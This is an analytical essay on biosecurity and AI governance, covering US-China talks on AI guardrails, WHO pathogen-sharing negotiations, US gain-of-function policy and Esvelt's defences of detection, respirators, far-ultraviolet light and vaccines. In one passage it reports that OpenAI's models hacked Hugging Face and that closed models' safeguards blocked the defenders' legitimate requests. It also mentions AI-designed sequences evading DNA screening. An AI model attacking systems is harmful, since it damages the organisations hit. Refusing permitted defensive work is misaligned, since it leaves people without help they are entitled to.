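Even successful cooperation on one weapon is a poor guide to how a country will act on another. The Soviet Union, for example, was secretly violating the Biological Weapons Convention throughout the Kalahari affair.

### Does restraint help those who stay outside it?

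Trump argued for racing ahead in September, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News. People who hold this view think an agreement restricts only those who keep it, since terrorists give up nothing and a rival who cheats gains on everyone else. They also see the lead as a defence. Bessent argues that American laboratories have to stay ahead because that is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. He also credits the lead with making the talks possible, and told CNBC in May that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead.

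The best evidence for this view comes from Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After OpenAI's models hacked the company in the summer of 2026, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards, which had done nothing to stop the attack, blocked the team's requests. Delangue told the Security Council that the team used an open Chinese model instead.

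When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Sam Altman also slowed OpenAI's work, and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Trump opposed a slowdown. He called fears about AI a hoax, told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and posted before Xi's visit that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the guardrail.

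By 20 November Trump sounded less sure. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said when he announced the joint guardrails. According to KJZZ's report, from the American public broadcaster NPR, growing technology outages at home had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Trump and Amodei now both say they want some limits that China shares, though they may still disagree about everything those limits would contain.

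The claim that restraint helps outsiders is partly right. If the leading companies paused for two months and nobody else did, open-weight models would trail theirs by two months instead of four, so defenders would have better tools than attackers for less time. But the models available to a terrorist would be no better than without the pause, and might be slightly worse if open developers learn from what the leaders release. A pause therefore hurts defenders only to the extent that they would have used the lost time to prepare.

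Restraint can also be much narrower than a pause. A company can keep improving its models while withholding help with weapons, and it can give vetted hospitals and security teams fuller access. Arranging this access beforehand would have addressed Delangue's complaint. Amodei presented a similar plan to the Security Council. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system.

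A state that doesn't want biological weapons would lose nothing by agreeing to such a ban. But the ban would add little by itself, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids these weapons however they are made, and no terrorist would obey the ban. Its value would depend on whether it committed governments to controls on access, such as DNA screening and tests of models before release. Those controls would also restrict people who never agreed to the ban, which answers most of the objection. They are a weaker answer where a dangerous ability can't be separated from a useful one, because a model that gets better at biology in general will usually get better at the harmful parts too.

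### Secrets, blame and suspicion

The United States and China would need reporting rules before a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents could work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, divides the possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. Most of the experts' examples are computer accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or an unintended cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

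Deliberate attacks are harder to report because a useful warning contains information that a rival would like to have. Suppose an American company notices that someone in China is trying to get help with a dangerous virus. Telling Beijing might prevent an attack, but it would also reveal what the company can detect and how closely it watches users there. If the user was in fact an innocent scientist, the warning could get him detained. A description of a new biological danger might also help an attacker if it leaked. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful when relations are bad, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Early messages would probably contain little more than notice of an incident, its general type, and whom to call.

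An outbreak would strain the channel much more than a hacked website would, because it might take months to learn whether the outbreak was an attack. The two countries' record on Covid-19 is discouraging. In 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan. The White House website, which carries the fact sheet on Xi's visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), also has a page called "Lab Leak: The True Origins of Covid-19".

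A denial sent through the channel would not change anyone's mind, because guilty and innocent governments would both send one. An early warning could be more informative. As a hypothetical example, suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that China is responsible for an outbreak on its territory. They also think an innocent government would warn them promptly 60% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a prompt warning should reduce their suspicion to 4%, and silence should raise it to 36%. A clever attacker would learn to send warnings too. But a habit of early notice is still worth building before a crisis, because silence during one would look like guilt even if a slow local official caused it.

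Each government might still suspect that a state was behind an attack blamed on terrorists. The FBI traced the anthrax letters to an army scientist acting alone, an account that a foreign government might refuse to believe. Washington already doubts that Chinese military research is entirely defensive, and an agreement about third parties would not let inspectors into any military laboratory. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance what the country where an attack began would provide, such as samples, laboratory records and access to suspects. A government with something to hide would still have reasons to refuse, but it would then be breaking a specific promise.

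### A proposal on open models and biology

Jack Goldsmith, a specialist in AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, makes the most direct proposal for joint work on biological risks in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*. He builds on the Livermore workshop and argues that open models endanger every state, though no single state owns them. He concedes that specialised biological design tools do not yet seem able to produce pathogens that are dangerous on a large scale, so part of the risk he describes is still in the future.

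He first recommends that the United States build a larger intelligence effort on biological threats. It would watch open-source communities and hidden parts of the internet for signs that people were working together on harmful models, and it would not rule out exchanging intelligence with China. He also recommends common standards for screening laboratory work on dangerous agents, including criteria for judging risk and rules for reporting. Allies would adopt them first, and the United States would seek Chinese cooperation in good faith.

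The intelligence exchange looks difficult. American agencies would monitor forums that Chinese developers use, and Beijing would reasonably see that as spying. Like a company's warning, each tip would raise questions about sources and innocent users, and neither side could easily tell whether the other was holding back. Occasional warnings about a specific threat are more realistic. The Soviet Union, for example, lost little by revealing what it had seen at the Kalahari test site.

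Shared standards for screening DNA orders are much more promising. China has no national rule on screening, but some of its largest DNA sellers say they already do it, and the two governments could adopt the existing international standard without negotiating a new one. Neither country would lose ground in AI or have to open a military site. Unlike an agreement about future models, screening would also work against people using models that are already public.

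Goldsmith says less about the developers who publish the models. He doesn't ask them to test for dangerous biological abilities before release or to leave the most hazardous material out of training, although these steps would reduce the risk at its source. Bessent hopes to exchange methods for testing models, and these steps would fit naturally into that exchange. Each side could describe how it tests and what result would make it delay a release, without sharing the test questions or the model's answers.

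China would probably resist a limit on publishing weights, especially one proposed by a government that is also restricting its access to chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department again tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. DNA screening would be a modest goal for that meeting, and each country could begin with its own sellers.

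## Sharing pathogen samples and data when they could be misused

Sharing samples and genetic data from outbreaks is riskier than screening DNA orders, which gives an attacker nothing useful, because the shared information can help someone spread a disease as well as fight it. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and companies elsewhere began designing tests and vaccines within days, without waiting for a sample. A skilled attacker might also learn something from a published sequence, and many public databases can be used anonymously.

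### What countries would share and receive

The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks prompted by Covid-19. At least 60 countries must join before it takes effect, which could take years (Greenup and Morich, 2025, *The Pandemic Agreement Is Adopted*). No country can join yet because, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, the agreement will open for signature only after members adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS).

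The IGWG Bureau's *Draft PABS Annex* (2026) sets out the basic exchange. The officials who run the talks wrote it in March, and negotiators have since changed parts of it. Under the draft, a country that identified a pathogen with pandemic potential would first assess the risk. It would then send samples to a laboratory in a WHO network, upload the genetic sequence to a WHO-recognised database, and pass on clinical information. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier so that others could trace it.

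In return, manufacturers that use the system would sign contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic, each would aim to offer the WHO 20% of its vaccines, medicines and tests as it made them, at least half of that as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. Manufacturers would also pay an annual contribution and provide at least two other kinds of help of their choice, such as training or licences for factories in developing countries.

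These benefits give governments an incentive to report outbreaks they might otherwise keep quiet for fear of the consequences. When South Africa reported the omicron variant in November 2021, for example, other countries restricted travel from the region within days.

### Who may see the data

The draft is stricter about samples than about data. Laboratories in the network would have to meet national and international safety and security standards and tell the WHO whenever they passed a sample on. They could lose their place in the network for breaking the rules. Database operators would have to protect their systems, give free access, and tell users what conditions apply, but the draft doesn't require them to check who those users are.

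A month earlier, a group of scientists and campaigning organisations had objected to anonymous access in a letter to the WHO's members, *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026). They wanted verified users bound by contract, records of who had used the data, and compulsory reports of accidents, security breaches and research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Their evidence that someone might misuse the data for a coordinated attack is thin, mainly a classroom exercise with chatbots and testimony to the US Senate. But checking users' identities is a modest precaution, and the case for it doesn't depend on such an attack being likely.

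Richer countries often press others to take biosecurity seriously, but in the WHO talks on sharing pathogen samples and data they favour anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. *Concerns Over Bureau's Text on PABS Annex*, a letter to the officials running the talks, says that 80 developing countries supported user registration and enforceable contracts for everyone who receives samples or data. These countries are mainly concerned about fairness, since they cannot ask a company to share what it makes from their data if nobody knows the company has used it. Registration would also help investigators trace misuse.

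There is good evidence that registration can work on a large scale, though the usual objection is that it slows science down. The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction?* answers that many scientific databases already verify users and have them sign agreements while serving tens of thousands of researchers. GISAID, through which scientists shared millions of coronavirus sequences, also requires a login. These examples are weaker evidence that registration improves security, because a login may record only the name a user chose to give.

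### Why nine rounds were not enough

Members began negotiating the annex in July 2025, missed a deadline in May 2026, and finished their ninth round in November without agreement. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the two incompatible designs they were considering.

African countries propose a "federated" system in which samples and data stay with the country or region that supplied them. A user would register once with a central catalogue, which would pass each request to whoever held the data. The data holder would run the analysis and send out only the results. The proposal cites a European project that answers such requests in 5 to 30 minutes across 22 countries. The European Union prefers a "hybrid" system. Samples would go through the WHO's network, but scientists could keep sharing sequences on various platforms. Legal duties would depend on the user and on how serious the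 emergency is.

The federated design is safer if it works, because users never receive files they could leak. But a vaccine developer usually needs the sequence itself, so some copies would still have to be shared. The hybrid design is closer to what scientists do now. Third World Network, an advocacy group, objects that it would let some users obtain data anonymously and without promising anything in return.

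Knowledge Ecology International, another advocacy group, wants to separate companies' duty to share pandemic products from their access to pathogen data. Governments would let a company sell pandemic products only if it had a binding agreement with the WHO to share them, wherever it had obtained its data. Companies couldn't avoid their obligations by downloading a sequence from another source, and negotiators could set the rules for data access on grounds of speed and safety. But the plan would depend on the governments of large markets enforcing it, and the United States has left the WHO.

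Many countries that supply samples distrust any arrangement in which they hand over material first and hope for vaccines later. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO laboratories after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it couldn't afford. During Covid-19, rich countries obtained enough vaccine for their populations while poor ones received a fraction of what they needed, according to Down To Earth's *Civil society, scientists raise alarm over safety gaps in WHO pandemic pact*. At the opening of the ninth round of the pandemic annex talks, Indonesia said that no country wants its response "to depend on charity" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Pakistan said that countries would share quickly "when they can see what comes back".

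Countries also disagree about sharing in international emergencies short of a pandemic. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports a delegate's complaint that some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause such an emergency but won't promise to share products when one occurs. Ramakrishnan works for Third World Network, so this is one side's account. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports that the European Union has begun to accept some product sharing in these emergencies.

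Members plan further rounds of talks in January, February and March 2027. They want the annex ready for May's World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO members, according to news.at. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that target.

### Looking for viruses before they infect anyone

Negotiators also disagree about how soon a country must report a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan writes that many countries, particularly developed ones, want new pathogens reported within 24 hours of being identified. Others reply that their scientists may find new pathogens in remote places where they pose no immediate risk to people. American officials disagreed over a similar question about DEEP VZN, a programme to find unknown viruses in wild animals.

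In October 2021, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a virus-discovery program led by Washington State University, and planned to spend about $125 million on it over five years in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Teams would collect samples from animals, and laboratories would study new viruses to judge which might threaten people.

Supporters of the programme argued that it made sense to look for new viruses in animals, because most new epidemic diseases come from them. A government that knew which viruses were circulating nearby could reduce risky contact between people and animals and prepare tests or vaccines early. The programme would also train local laboratory staff, which would be useful whatever the search found.

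Kevin Esvelt objected that such research would inform attackers too. A catalogue of thousands of obscure animal viruses is little use to a malicious actor who doesn't know which of them, if any, could cause a pandemic. He could learn that from research that credibly identified one. In August 2022 Esvelt told a Senate subcommittee that identifying such a virus would amount to spreading weapons as lethal as nuclear ones.

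Whether publishing a finding about a dangerous virus does more good than harm depends largely on how many people could misuse it. Suppose researchers correctly identify a virus that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a natural pandemic, and early warning would prevent 30% of the deaths. On average, the warning would prevent 0.03% of a pandemic's death toll each year. Also suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30,000 people could attempt an attack and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. If they would otherwise have nothing as dangerous to use, publishing does more harm than good once about 1.4% of attempts succeed, even if the same preparations also prevent 30% of the deaths in an attack. If only 300 people could attempt an attack, publishing would do more good than harm even if every attempt succeeded. People who think biological attacks require rare skills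 therefore have much less reason to worry about virus hunting than Esvelt does.

Other critics doubted that the method would work. In 2018 the virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* that scientists cannot predict which animal virus will cause the next pandemic, and that governments should watch for infections in people instead. If they are right, DEEP VZN's findings would have been less useful to both attackers and vaccine makers, since both would have relied on the same predictions.

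USAID ended the programme in 2023, about two years into a planned five, after White House officials and Republican senators had raised concerns about both accidents and misuse. The agency gave little public explanation, so it's unclear which argument persuaded it. Monitoring people who work with animals could preserve part of the programme's benefit, because it finds viruses that have already reached humans.

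### The American research policy of July 2026

A broader policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), has since banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. This is work that could seriously harm society, for example by making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, or by recreating an extinct one. A project that only might have such a result can be funded after an independent board reviews it and concludes that it falls outside the ban.

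The policy also bans federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person of concern. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says the ban covers researchers in China. Other work abroad needs a risk assessment. Violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The ban's main security benefit is that it prevents experiments whose results someone could steal, leak or publish. Earlier American rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment, whereas this policy can apply to any biological agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomes the change because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do. But the ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and it generally allows purely computational work,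 which might also produce hazardous information.

The same breadth makes the policy hard to apply. Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks it could turn out too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Of 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 while it wrote the policy, about half concerned tuberculosis. Because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, stopping those projects probably did little to prevent a pandemic.

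Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the policy will make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. The review board should normally take no more than 90 days, but an unchecked outbreak that doubled every two weeks would grow about 86-fold in that time. Officials can request a faster review when research is critical to national security or responds directly to a declared emergency, but some of the most useful work may come before that declaration. Ordinary testing and sequencing of patients' samples should not need review, so the delay would mainly affect experiments on how a pathogen might change.

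The restrictions on foreign work could also deprive the United States of early information. The coronavirus sequence became public in January 2020, before the Chinese government had released it, because the Shanghai scientist Zhang Yongzhen let Edward Holmes, a longtime collaborator in Sydney, post it online. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day. But American funding did not guarantee openness at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which failed to provide laboratory records that US officials later requested.

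The ban on the most dangerous experiments therefore looks easier to justify than the ban on funding life sciences research in whole countries. The country-wide ban stops harmless projects too, and cuts some of the contacts through which scientists might first hear of an outbreak. It is also hard to reconcile with the Biological Weapons Convention's promise of peaceful scientific exchange.

### Tiers, vetting and delay

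During an outbreak, doctors and test makers need the pathogen's sequence immediately, while an attacker usually gains little from a disease that is already spreading. When a pathogen exists only in a remote animal or a laboratory, an attacker may gain more from the data than doctors do. *Tiered access* accounts for this difference by leaving most data open and restricting the small part that would be most useful for causing harm.

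| | Effect on outbreak response | Effect on a malicious actor | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Fastest | No obstacle | Suppliers who can't trace how others use their data |
| Registration | Slight delay | Leaves a record, unless the name is false | Users who need anonymity |
| Vetted users | Slow, unless vetting happens in advance | Stops many outsiders, but not a trusted insider | Scientists without a well-known employer |
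| Delayed publication | Dangerous for outbreak data | Helps if defenders use the time | Researchers who have to wait |

The European Genome-Phenome Archive, which holds human genetic data, already combines identity checks with access agreements, as *CSO Letter to EU* points out. These controls are meant to protect privacy, but a similar system could protect hazardous pathogen data. Restrictions work best on new data, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

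Delaying publication helps when defenders can fix the problem first, as they did when AI-designed sequences evaded DNA screening software. Fixing the software took months, but developing a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus could take years, and other scientists might make the same discovery in the meantime.

Deciding quickly who may see a restricted finding is also difficult. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of bird flu experiments and share those details only with people who needed them, but nobody had a working system for deciding who those people were. In 2012 the board reconsidered revised versions of the papers, and the journals published them in full. Vetting hospitals, public health laboratories and vaccine developers before an emergency would avoid some of that difficulty.

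Someone would still have to run the system, and Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* warns that governments can manipulate data or block access during political disputes. Supplying countries would have little reason to cooperate if foreign officials could deny their scientists data from their own patients. The laboratory that supplied a sample should therefore automatically keep access to that sample's data, and other applicants need published criteria and a quick way to appeal. Under the federated model, African countries would hold the data themselves, which protects them from exclusion. But each country or region would have to check users well enough that an applicant refused by one can't get the data from another.

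## Detection, protective equipment and vaccines as a second line

Vetting users, screening DNA orders and guarding AI models all aim to stop a malicious actor from obtaining a pathogen, but each leaves gaps. A second line of defence is designed on the assumption that someone has got through. A good respirator filters out a virus whether it came from a terrorist, a careless laboratory or a bat, so its protection doesn't depend on knowing an attacker's motives or on what treaties he has signed.

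Kevin Esvelt built his 2022 plan, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, on this idea. "Delay" means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials scarce, partly through DNA screening. Esvelt expects this only to buy time, and he wants governments to use that time to build systems that detect any new epidemic early and prevent nearly all infections. His standard is that food, water, power, policing and health care should keep running through a pandemic that kills 90% of the people it infects, compared with a few per cent for the 1918 influenza.

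Most of the plan would also help against natural diseases, so it deserves attention even from people who think the threat of bioterrorism is overstated. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that Covid-19 cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. If a pandemic that costly has a 2% chance of starting each year, the average loss is $276 billion a year. A defence that reduced the loss by 1% would be worth about $2.8 billion a year, even if nobody released a pathogen on purpose.

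### Noticing an outbreak early

Doctors usually discover a new disease when several patients have an unexplained illness. That can take weeks if the symptoms look like flu, and years if, as with HIV, most infected people feel well at first. Esvelt proposes *metagenomic sequencing*, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular germs. Laboratories would take sewage from busy airports and arriving flights every day, read the fragments of DNA and RNA in it, and look for any fragment that keeps increasing at a steady percentage rate. A disease spreading through a population grows this way at first, so the laboratory doesn't need to know which germ it is looking for. The warning is stronger if the same fragment increases at several airports. Laboratories can then use more sensitive tests for that one germ to see how far it has spread.

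Esvelt estimated in 2022 that covering all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at major airports around the world might cost only tens of millions. His laboratory and its associated non-profits develop early-warning systems, so he isn't a neutral judge of their value. The British government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) was more cautious, saying that metagenomic methods still faced significant technical problems and would need considerable, sustained funding.

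Sewage testing for known germs already works. In 2022 it revealed poliovirus in north and east London, where doctors had reported no cases of paralysis, and health officials offered a booster vaccine to children aged one to nine in every London borough. The UK government's progress report *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) describes a new system that tests for 12 priority germs at 31 sites. During the Covid-19 pandemic, England's programme covered more than 300 sewage works but tested for only one virus.

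Britain has gone further with samples from patients. Eighteen National Health Service sites now use metagenomic sequencing on people with severe respiratory illness. It gives a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. The government wants 30 sites and plans to try air sampling in crowded places. Sewage testing can detect an infection that nobody has noticed, while hospital sequencing can't find a new disease until somebody is very ill. But a quick diagnosis helps the patient even when there is no epidemic, which makes the hospital system easier to justify.

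Suppose infections double every three days, and doctors would notice the outbreak once 8,000 people had caught the disease. A system that detects it two doublings earlier would find it six days sooner, when only 2,000 people had caught it. But the virus would then make up only about a quarter as much of the sewage sample, so a laboratory would have to read roughly four times as much genetic material to find it.

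The example assumes that infections double on schedule, but early spread is erratic, and one crowded wedding can cause as many infections as several doublings. It also leaves out false alarms. Sewage changes with the seasons and people's diets, so many fragments increase for harmless reasons, and someone has to check them. Finally, the example ends at detection, but officials lose the whole advantage if they spend the six days arguing about whether the signal is real.

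### Respirators for essential workers

Esvelt wants every essential worker to have a respirator they would trust with their life. He suggests improving the powered air-purifying respirator, which uses a battery-driven pump to push filtered air into a mask. The improved version would have to keep working when the wearer lifted the mask to adjust it, be comfortable and even stylish, and leave most of the face visible. Workers lose protection when they take a respirator off to talk or drink.

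Even an excellent filter leaves some risk. Esvelt roughly estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might encounter as many as 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a powered respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six. He proposes adding small germicidal lamps inside the device to inactivate those. The wearer might also touch the contaminated outside of the mask when taking it off and then rub an eye, so designers need a safe way to remove and clean it.

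Relatively few people would need this equipment. Workers who produce food and water make up 2.7% of the American population, and warehousing and distribution workers make up 1.2%. Adding energy, police and national guards, health care and critical manufacturing brings the total to just over 10%. Broader definitions of essential work reach 16.5%, but they include people in finance, many of whom can work from home.

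Esvelt estimates that equipping a seventh of the population would cost less than $300 per person. If he means per worker, the bill for the United States would be about $15 billion. But in 2022 nobody had developed an affordable respirator that met his standard, although he thought it needed no fundamental advances. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, a follow-up by Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, including Esvelt, again calls for equipment that people can trust to block transmission. The British government, whose plans are more ordinary, is refilling its stockpiles of protective equipment and working out how to distribute them. It has also launched a competition for new protective systems that don't rely on drugs.

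The reusable rubber half-masks that painters and builders wear would be a cheaper start. They filter air well, but they muffle speech and become uncomfortable over a long shift.

Protective equipment alone won't keep a power station running. An engineer with a perfect respirator may still stay home if her children have none. The station may also need a spare part from a country whose factories have closed, so Esvelt wants governments to identify such parts in advance and either stockpile them or find local suppliers.

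### Cleaner indoor air

People are most willing to wear respirators when a disease frightens them. A disease that seems mild, or takes years to cause symptoms, could infect much of the population before people start wearing them. Esvelt therefore also wants buildings to have systems that clean the air, which protect people even if they don't know about the outbreak.

Ventilation and filters are the familiar ways to remove viruses from indoor air. If virus particles mix evenly through a room, tripling the supply of clean air cuts their concentration to about a third. Passenger aircraft change their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when the ventilation is running, and Esvelt notes that they were considerably safer than other indoor places during the Covid-19 pandemic. Bringing schools and offices up to that level would be expensive and often noisy.

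Far-ultraviolet light (roughly 200 to 230 nanometres) might achieve more. It kills viruses and bacteria, but proteins absorb it so strongly that it hardly gets through the dead outer layer of the skin or the film of tears over the eye. Ordinary germicidal ultraviolet light can damage living cells, so installers have to point it at the ceiling.

The light's usefulness depends on how much of it people can safely receive. According to Esvelt, every 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of the germs it reaches. In 2022 an American body that sets workplace limits allowed a daily dose of 478 millijoules per square centimetre of skin. Spread over eight hours, that is about 1 millijoule a minute, enough to kill 90% of the germs in the air every minute or two. An international body allowed only 23 millijoules a day, and at that level killing 90% would take about 20 times as long.

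In the summary, Esvelt makes the stronger claim that overhead lights can do this in seconds. Speed matters because two people talking face to face breathe each other's air almost at once. But a lamp giving 1 millijoule a second all day would deliver about 60 times the more generous limit. Esvelt suggests lamps that brighten only when someone talks, coughs or sneezes. To compete on price, these would need light-emitting diodes at least 50 times more efficient than those of 2022.

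The safety evidence is encouraging but limited. In one study, hairless mice prone to skin cancer received nearly the American daily exposure limit five days a week for 66 weeks, without apparent harm. Researchers still need to study how the lamps affect eyes, open wounds and people exposed for long periods. Very strong lamps can also produce ozone. In 2022, there was little evidence on whether the lamps prevent infections in real buildings. Esvelt proposes installing them at many sites, switching on a randomly chosen half, and counting infections for a year. A government should have that result before it buys lamps for every school.

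He hopes employers will eventually pay for the lamps, because common infections cost the United States about $2,000 per worker in 2017. But at 2022 prices the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per person if ten people work in that space. The lamps would have to prevent at least half of those workers' illness to pay for themselves, and workers catch some of it at home. Until prices fall, the lamps make most sense in crowded places such as hospital waiting rooms.

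### Vaccines and treatments

Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of seeing a new virus's genetic sequence, but testing, making and distributing it takes much longer. The G7 countries have set a target of 100 days, known as the 100 Days Mission. Esvelt thinks even this is too slow. The omicron variant infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans within 100 days of first being sequenced in South Africa.

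If infections doubled every three days, they would double 33 times in 100 days, enough in principle to turn one infection into more than eight billion. Real epidemics slow down well before that, as people stay at home or become immune. If other measures stretched the doubling time to 25 days, infections would grow only 16-fold during the 100-day wait for a vaccine. Respirators and clean air therefore make vaccines more useful by leaving more people to protect when the doses arrive.

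Much of the work on a vaccine can be done before an outbreak. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine took only months to develop in 2020 because researchers had already spent years on a method they could adapt to a new virus. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to prepare prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, and to have major hospitals keep clinical trial staff and contracts ready. They also propose a reserve of private laboratories and factories, modelled on the arrangement under which US airlines promise aircraft to the military in an emergency.

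Moderna's new centre at Harwell has added to Britain's manufacturing capacity and should be able to make up to 250 million vaccine doses a year. Scientists at Cambridge have also used AI to design a vaccine meant to work against whole families of viruses. But factories can't help until there is a vaccine to make. In May 2026 the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The outbreak led to urgent calls for vaccine proposals, although scientists had known about the virus since 2007.

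Researchers may never develop vaccines for some diseases, and they have failed to develop one for HIV in four decades of trying. Treatments could still save people who are already ill, and governments can stockpile drugs that work against several related viruses before they know which one will appear. Esvelt supports this work but objects to relying on it. A 2021 American plan for pandemic preparedness would have spent more than two-thirds of its money on medicine, leaving much less for measures that prevent infection.

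### Combining the measures

None of these defences has to be perfect if several work together. Suppose each infected person infects three others, cleaner air cuts transmission by 40%, and respirators cut it by 50%. With cleaner air alone, each case infects 1.8 others, and with respirators alone, 1.5, so the outbreak keeps growing either way. If both are in place and work independently, each case infects only 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks.

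The table shows how easily that result could change.

| Situation | People each case infects |
|---|---|
| No measures | 3 |
| Both measures work independently | 0.9 |
| Both work, but each is only four-fifths as effective | 1.2 |
| Both work, but largely prevent the same infections | Up to 1.5 |
| Both work independently, but each case would otherwise infect five others | 1.5 |

Even with a reproduction number of 0.9, the outbreak takes a long time to end. A thousand infectious people would lead to about 9,000 more infections (1,000 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1). A third measure that lowered the reproduction number to 0.5 would reduce this to about 1,000. Early detection helps in the same proportion as before. At 0.9, if the 2,000 people in the earlier example are all still infectious when the measures start, about 18,000 more infections follow, compared with 72,000 if 8,000 people are infectious.

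The weakest assumption here is that the measures work independently. Lamps in a hospital and respirators for its staff would prevent some of the same infections, and neither would prevent infections at a family dinner. The calculation also uses an average rate of spread for everyone, though a few people may cause most of the spread, and it leaves out new cases arriving from abroad.

This second line also depends on people's cooperation. Respirators, for example, don't protect workers who refuse to wear them. *Britain's Biological Security Strategy*, from King's College London, criticised the country for still favouring technology and treating research on behaviour as secondary, even after Covid-19. It argued that social scientists should help design these systems from the start, because countermeasures may not work well in a frightened or divided community.

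### Whether defences deter anyone

A stockpiled respirator can save a nurse's life even if the attacker has never heard of it. It deters him only if knowing about it persuades him not to attack, which is much harder to achieve. Official documents tend to treat these two benefits as one.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use "deterrence by denial" to cover both keeping weapons out of an adversary's hands and frustrating his aims. They consider both denial and punishment insufficient against biological attacks, because governments may be unable to identify the attacker, who may also be a private group or a state willing to take the risk. They instead propose "deterrence by resilience", arguing that an attack becomes less attractive, even without a threat to retaliate, if a country can limit the harm and recover quickly.

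This is deterrence by denial with a different emphasis, since it still depends on persuading the attacker that he won't get what he wants. The emphasis is useful because, in the formula from the first section, guarding materials lowers p, the chance of success, while resilience mainly lowers G, the value of success to the attacker.

How much these defences deter an attacker depends on what he values. A state looking for a military advantage would gain little from making a few enemy soldiers ill and turning the rest of the world against it. A group that wants to bring down civilisation might give up if it became convinced that civilisation would survive. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible would still see some value in a smaller attack.

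Suppose such a person thinks a pathogen would give him a 10% chance of killing a million people, an average of 100,000 deaths. Better defences reduce this to a 1% chance of killing 10,000, an average of 100. If he expects a bomb to kill 200, he will probably use the bomb instead. He still attacks, but the expected number of deaths has fallen from 100,000 to 200, or by 99.8%. If he has no other weapon, he may still use the pathogen, because he expects it to kill 100 people on average.

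To be deterred, an attacker also has to believe that the defences work. Aum Shinrikyo's leader decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick, and he might have thought the same of American claims about respirators. A government could try to convince sceptics by publishing full details, but these would also show where the gaps are. This makes it extremely hard to meet Esvelt's condition for deterring zealots, which is that every method open to them must visibly fail. Esvelt doubts that adequate defences will cover all of humanity soon.

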